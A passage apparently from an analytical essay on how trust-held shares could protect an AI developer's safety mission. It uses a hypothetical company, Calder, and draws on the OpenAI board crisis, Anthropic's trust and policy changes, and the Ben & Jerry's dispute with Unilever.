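A company can also get a developer's technology by hiring its staff and licensing its models. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a chatbot developer that, like Anthropic, was a public benefit corporation. Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the staff, and reportedly agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly for a licence. It did not buy the company, so a veto over share purchases and mergers would probably not have applied. Britain's competition authority later decided that the deal counted as a merger under its own rules, but cleared it.

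If Calder's trust had a board share, its directors could refuse the licence and threaten to sue anyone who took trade secrets. The hirer would then get the people without the weights, which would make the deal much less attractive. But employees can defeat a board just by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

No investor could outvote OpenAI's nonprofit board. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, who also sat on the board. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the dismissal only moments before. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

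By 19 November, Microsoft had offered Altman and his colleagues a new research team. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join it unless the board resigned and Altman came back. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to dismiss Altman. The board then gave in, and only one of the four directors kept a seat.

The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft had money, computers and existing rights to OpenAI's technology. If Calder licenses its technology to a cloud partner today, the licence could therefore weaken the trust's position in a staff dispute years later. OpenAI's directors also gave employees little reason to support them, since their public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Better preparation might have won over some staff, but a trust-held share cannot prevent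 engineers from leaving.

### Suppliers and lenders

AI developers need so much computing power that their suppliers can influence them without owning any votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash on hand before the flotation. Future revenue will have to pay for most of the rest.

Suppose Calder owes a cloud company $10 billion this year and its revenue falls short. The cloud company offers to wait for the money if Calder releases its next model in March, before the safety tests finish in May. The veto share can't block this because nobody is trying to buy control of Calder. Directors elected by the trust could reject the offer, but Calder might then lose the computers it needs to serve its customers. The directors would have had much better options when Calder signed the contract, before it owed the money.

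Lenders create a similar problem if they take the weights as security. Calder's charter could require the trust's consent before a lender seizes them, but requiring consent to the original pledge is safer, because the trustees would then decide before Calder was in trouble.

### Gradual drift

A company can also abandon its mission through many small decisions, none of which looks like a change of control. Calder might shorten its tests from eight weeks to six, then let managers waive them for minor updates, then define most updates as minor. Only the board share could stop this, by letting the trustees replace directors who accepted the changes. The trustees would first have to hear about the changes and object to them.

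In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing dangerous models. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Fried and Reiter, Anthropic had previously paused work on a model it classified as dangerous, but would now end that practice if a competitor released a comparable or better one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

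Anthropic's trust already had the right to elect a board majority by then, but the directors it had chosen did not make up a majority until April. The change therefore isn't a fair test of what a trust-elected majority can do, and the trustees may have agreed with it anyway. A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But developers could use the same argument to justify almost any relaxation, so trustees need to decide in advance which commitments should hold whatever competitors do.

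The trust's directors also need enough votes to change a policy, not just to block a change. Fried and Reiter found that Anthropic's earlier charter could require approval from 61% of directors, or the consent of one investor-elected director, for matters listed in an unpublished agreement. Four of seven directors is only 57%. If Calder had a similar rule for safety policy, the trust's directors could stop a further relaxation but couldn't undo an earlier one on their own.

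### The Department of War's demand

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic an ultimatum. According to Small Wars Journal, he demanded unrestricted use of Claude, including for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic declined.

That refusal required only managers willing to risk the consequences, so neither version of Calder's share would have been necessary. The board share would help if the managers wanted to give in, because the trust's directors could overrule or dismiss them. But the trustees might also side with the government. A promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit does not settle whether a company should supply its country's armed forces without conditions, and trustees with careers in national security may disagree with those from AI safety.

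A refusal can also send the work to a competitor. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, warned in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* that punishing Anthropic while rewarding OpenAI would teach every developer to comply. *Three Labs With a Plan and a Memorandum* interprets a later government memorandum as barring suppliers from enforcing their terms of use against the government, although officials can waive the rule. On that reading, a developer can't protect its limits by writing them into the contract, so it has to decide whether to sell at all.

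If the government wanted a special share of its own, as it did at U.S. Steel, Calder's trustees could use the veto share to refuse, provided their consent right covered new classes of share. They would still have to obey a valid law.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

The best evidence of what happens when the people protecting a company's mission fight its owner comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board responsible for the company's social mission and brand. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

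Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private for about 20 years. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, they decided not to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli manufacturer because it sold ice cream in the West Bank. At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities.

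The directors had an express power to block trademark licences they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. In June 2022 Unilever nevertheless gave the manufacturer rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the trademarks, so he could keep selling in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. The directors sued after the transfer had closed, and settled that December. They sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement.

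In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. It then spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors. The limit removed the chair and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

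Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They think the same thing happened at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames the owner, arguing that a parent company can mistreat a subsidiary with a social purpose because nothing restrains the parent. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) also describes a troubled partnership. The events fit both explanations. The subsidiary's directors started a dispute over an issue that was not among the social priorities listed in the merger documents, and Unilever could bypass them because it controlled everything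 except the mission and the brand.

The size of the damage is less certain than Fried and Reiter's conclusion suggests. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the announcement, but also that it published disappointing results around the same time. The OpenAI example is even weaker evidence that guardians defeat their own mission. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The crisis is much better evidence of the staff's power.

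With a board share, Calder's trustees would have an advantage over Ben & Jerry's directors, because the trustees' directors would appoint the chief executive and managers could not simply transfer the weights over the board's objections. A trust with only a veto share would be closer to the position of Ben & Jerry's board, which had a formal right while an opponent controlled the assets.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can challenge them

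Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that leaving such consequential decisions to Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission but could also cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

OpenAI has a different problem, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can learn what the company is planning without becoming responsible for its profits.

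Even guardians with full control may not know what their company is doing. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. At Anthropic, Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that managers bring to the board decisions about releasing a dangerous model. If managers don't, the trust's majority on the board may have no chance to vote on the decisions that matter most.

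The public can't easily force guardians to act. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to outsiders merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. State attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's duties, but the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, cited by Fried and Reiter, thinks they are too busy and understaffed to do it well.

Suppose that only Calder and its large shareholders can sue the trustees. The trustees would then risk a lawsuit for blocking a profitable release, but probably not for approving a reckless one, at least until it hurt the share price. Letting a university or a safety institute sue as well would make the risks more even, but it would also lead to more lawsuits.

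Trustees with no shares in Calder could oppose investors without losing money if the share price fell. But they would gain nothing by doing so, and might face furious employees and months of bad publicity. They would probably act in an obvious emergency. If the tests were ambiguous and a delay would cost billions, they would find it much easier to accept the managers' assurances.

### The argument over whether a trust is enough

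Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures" where its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. But the lawyers who designed the trust, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, wanted the trustees to remain open to challenge. Writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they described the shareholders' power to change the trust without its consent as "a kind of failsafe". The majority required for such a change was to rise over time, because they expected commitment to matter more as the technology grew more powerful.

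Fried and Reiter think this failsafe is the best part of the design. They argue that guardians can do too much, and not only too little as critics usually fear, because nobody can dismiss them or pay them according to how well they serve humanity. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried predicted that trustees who feared removal would back off if investors strongly objected. He also thought that needing the trust's agreement could slow a fast-moving business.

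Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the trustees alone when humanity really is at risk. That is plausible if everyone can see the danger, but a trust matters most when the evidence is disputed, and investors who stand to lose billions from a delay have a reason to doubt that evidence. Fried and Reiter also wrote before Anthropic went public. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, the failsafe no longer gives ordinary investors much protection.

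Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders leave, which would make the trust's shortage of AI safety expertise more serious. Tallarita is sceptical of the whole approach. Fried and Reiter quote his 2023 warning that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI developers need so much investment. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) discusses what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

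Tallarita's argument seems strongest for threats from suppliers and lenders and for mission drift, where the pressure comes from the company's need for money. It is weaker for a hostile bid, because a well-drafted share can block one at any price.

### Protection for bad managers

A share that can block a reckless bidder can also block one who would run the company better. If Calder's managers waste $20 billion on a failed data centre, shareholders can't rely on a takeover to replace them. Anthropic's plan for a staggered board after the founders' share ends raises the same concern. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved away from staggered boards this century, towards electing every director each year.

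Trustees with a board share can dismiss bad managers themselves, through their four directors. They may be slow to do so if they know more about biological weapons than data centres, so at least some of the directors they choose need commercial experience. Investors also knew the terms when they bought their shares, which answers a complaint about fairness, though the data centre is still a waste.

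Calder's managers also have to keep persuading investors and lenders to finance them, which discourages waste even without a takeover. But the same pressure can push the company to cut its safety tests. A founder can't remove that pressure without also removing one of the main checks on incompetence.

The veto share protects bad managers more than the board share does, because its holder can turn away a bidder but can't replace anyone. The veto share's terms could limit this by letting the trustees block a deal only if it threatens the safety commitment, and by requiring them to give written reasons within 30 days.

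### Terms for a stronger share

Calder's founders could combine the board share with a narrow veto. Each improvement would cost them something.

A defined trigger would specify exactly when a deal needs the trustees' consent. For example, it could cover any deal that gives an outsider more than 20% of the votes, or that licenses Calder's models to a company that hires more than a tenth of Calder's researchers within a year. Precise thresholds make the share predictable, but a buyer can avoid them by stopping at 19% or hiring slightly fewer people. A broader test would prevent more of these evasions but lead to more disputes.

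Merger-proof wording would stop Calder from cancelling the share by merging into an empty company, as the *Avatex* case showed. But it would also let the trustees hold up a harmless merger to extract concessions. In their 2022 settlement, Ben & Jerry's directors obtained $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy Palestinian almonds.

The asset clause should cover licences, pledges and copies of the weights as well as sales. It would need to exempt ordinary cloud hosting, where the host can't change the model or use it for its own purposes. Otherwise Calder would need the trust's consent to serve its customers. Lenders would probably charge more if they couldn't seize the company's most valuable asset without the trust's consent.

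Information rights would give the trustees test results before each release, private access to safety staff, and at least 30 days' notice of a major transfer, since five days is too short for anything complicated. But more people would know Calder's secrets, and the trustees would have to follow the rules on inside information. A month's delay could also let a competitor win a deal or launch a product first.

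If the trust held, say, $20 million for litigation in its own account, the trustees could go to court without asking Calder for money. The Reuters trustees keep only about £50,000. The cost would be trivial for a company worth $200 billion. The main risk is that trustees who can afford a lawsuit may bring a bad one.

Calder should also publish the trust deed. In urging Anthropic to publish its trust agreement and a related voting agreement, loops argued that the public has an interest in knowing who governs such powerful models. Publication would let investors and employees check whether the trustees were following their own rules. But it would also show a bidder the deed's weak points and make it impossible to correct the deed quietly.

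Finally, the founders need to decide how shareholders can remove the trust if it fails badly. A hard override might require 80% of all ordinary votes at two meetings six months apart, excluding the votes of anyone bidding for the company. Holders of just over 200 million shares could then keep the trust in place, even if its trustees were incompetent. An easier override would reduce that risk, but trustees would be less likely to make an unpopular decision if it could lose them their positions. The six months between meetings would give trustees time to explain their decision, which OpenAI's directors never had. Calder's engineers could still resign in the week of the decision.
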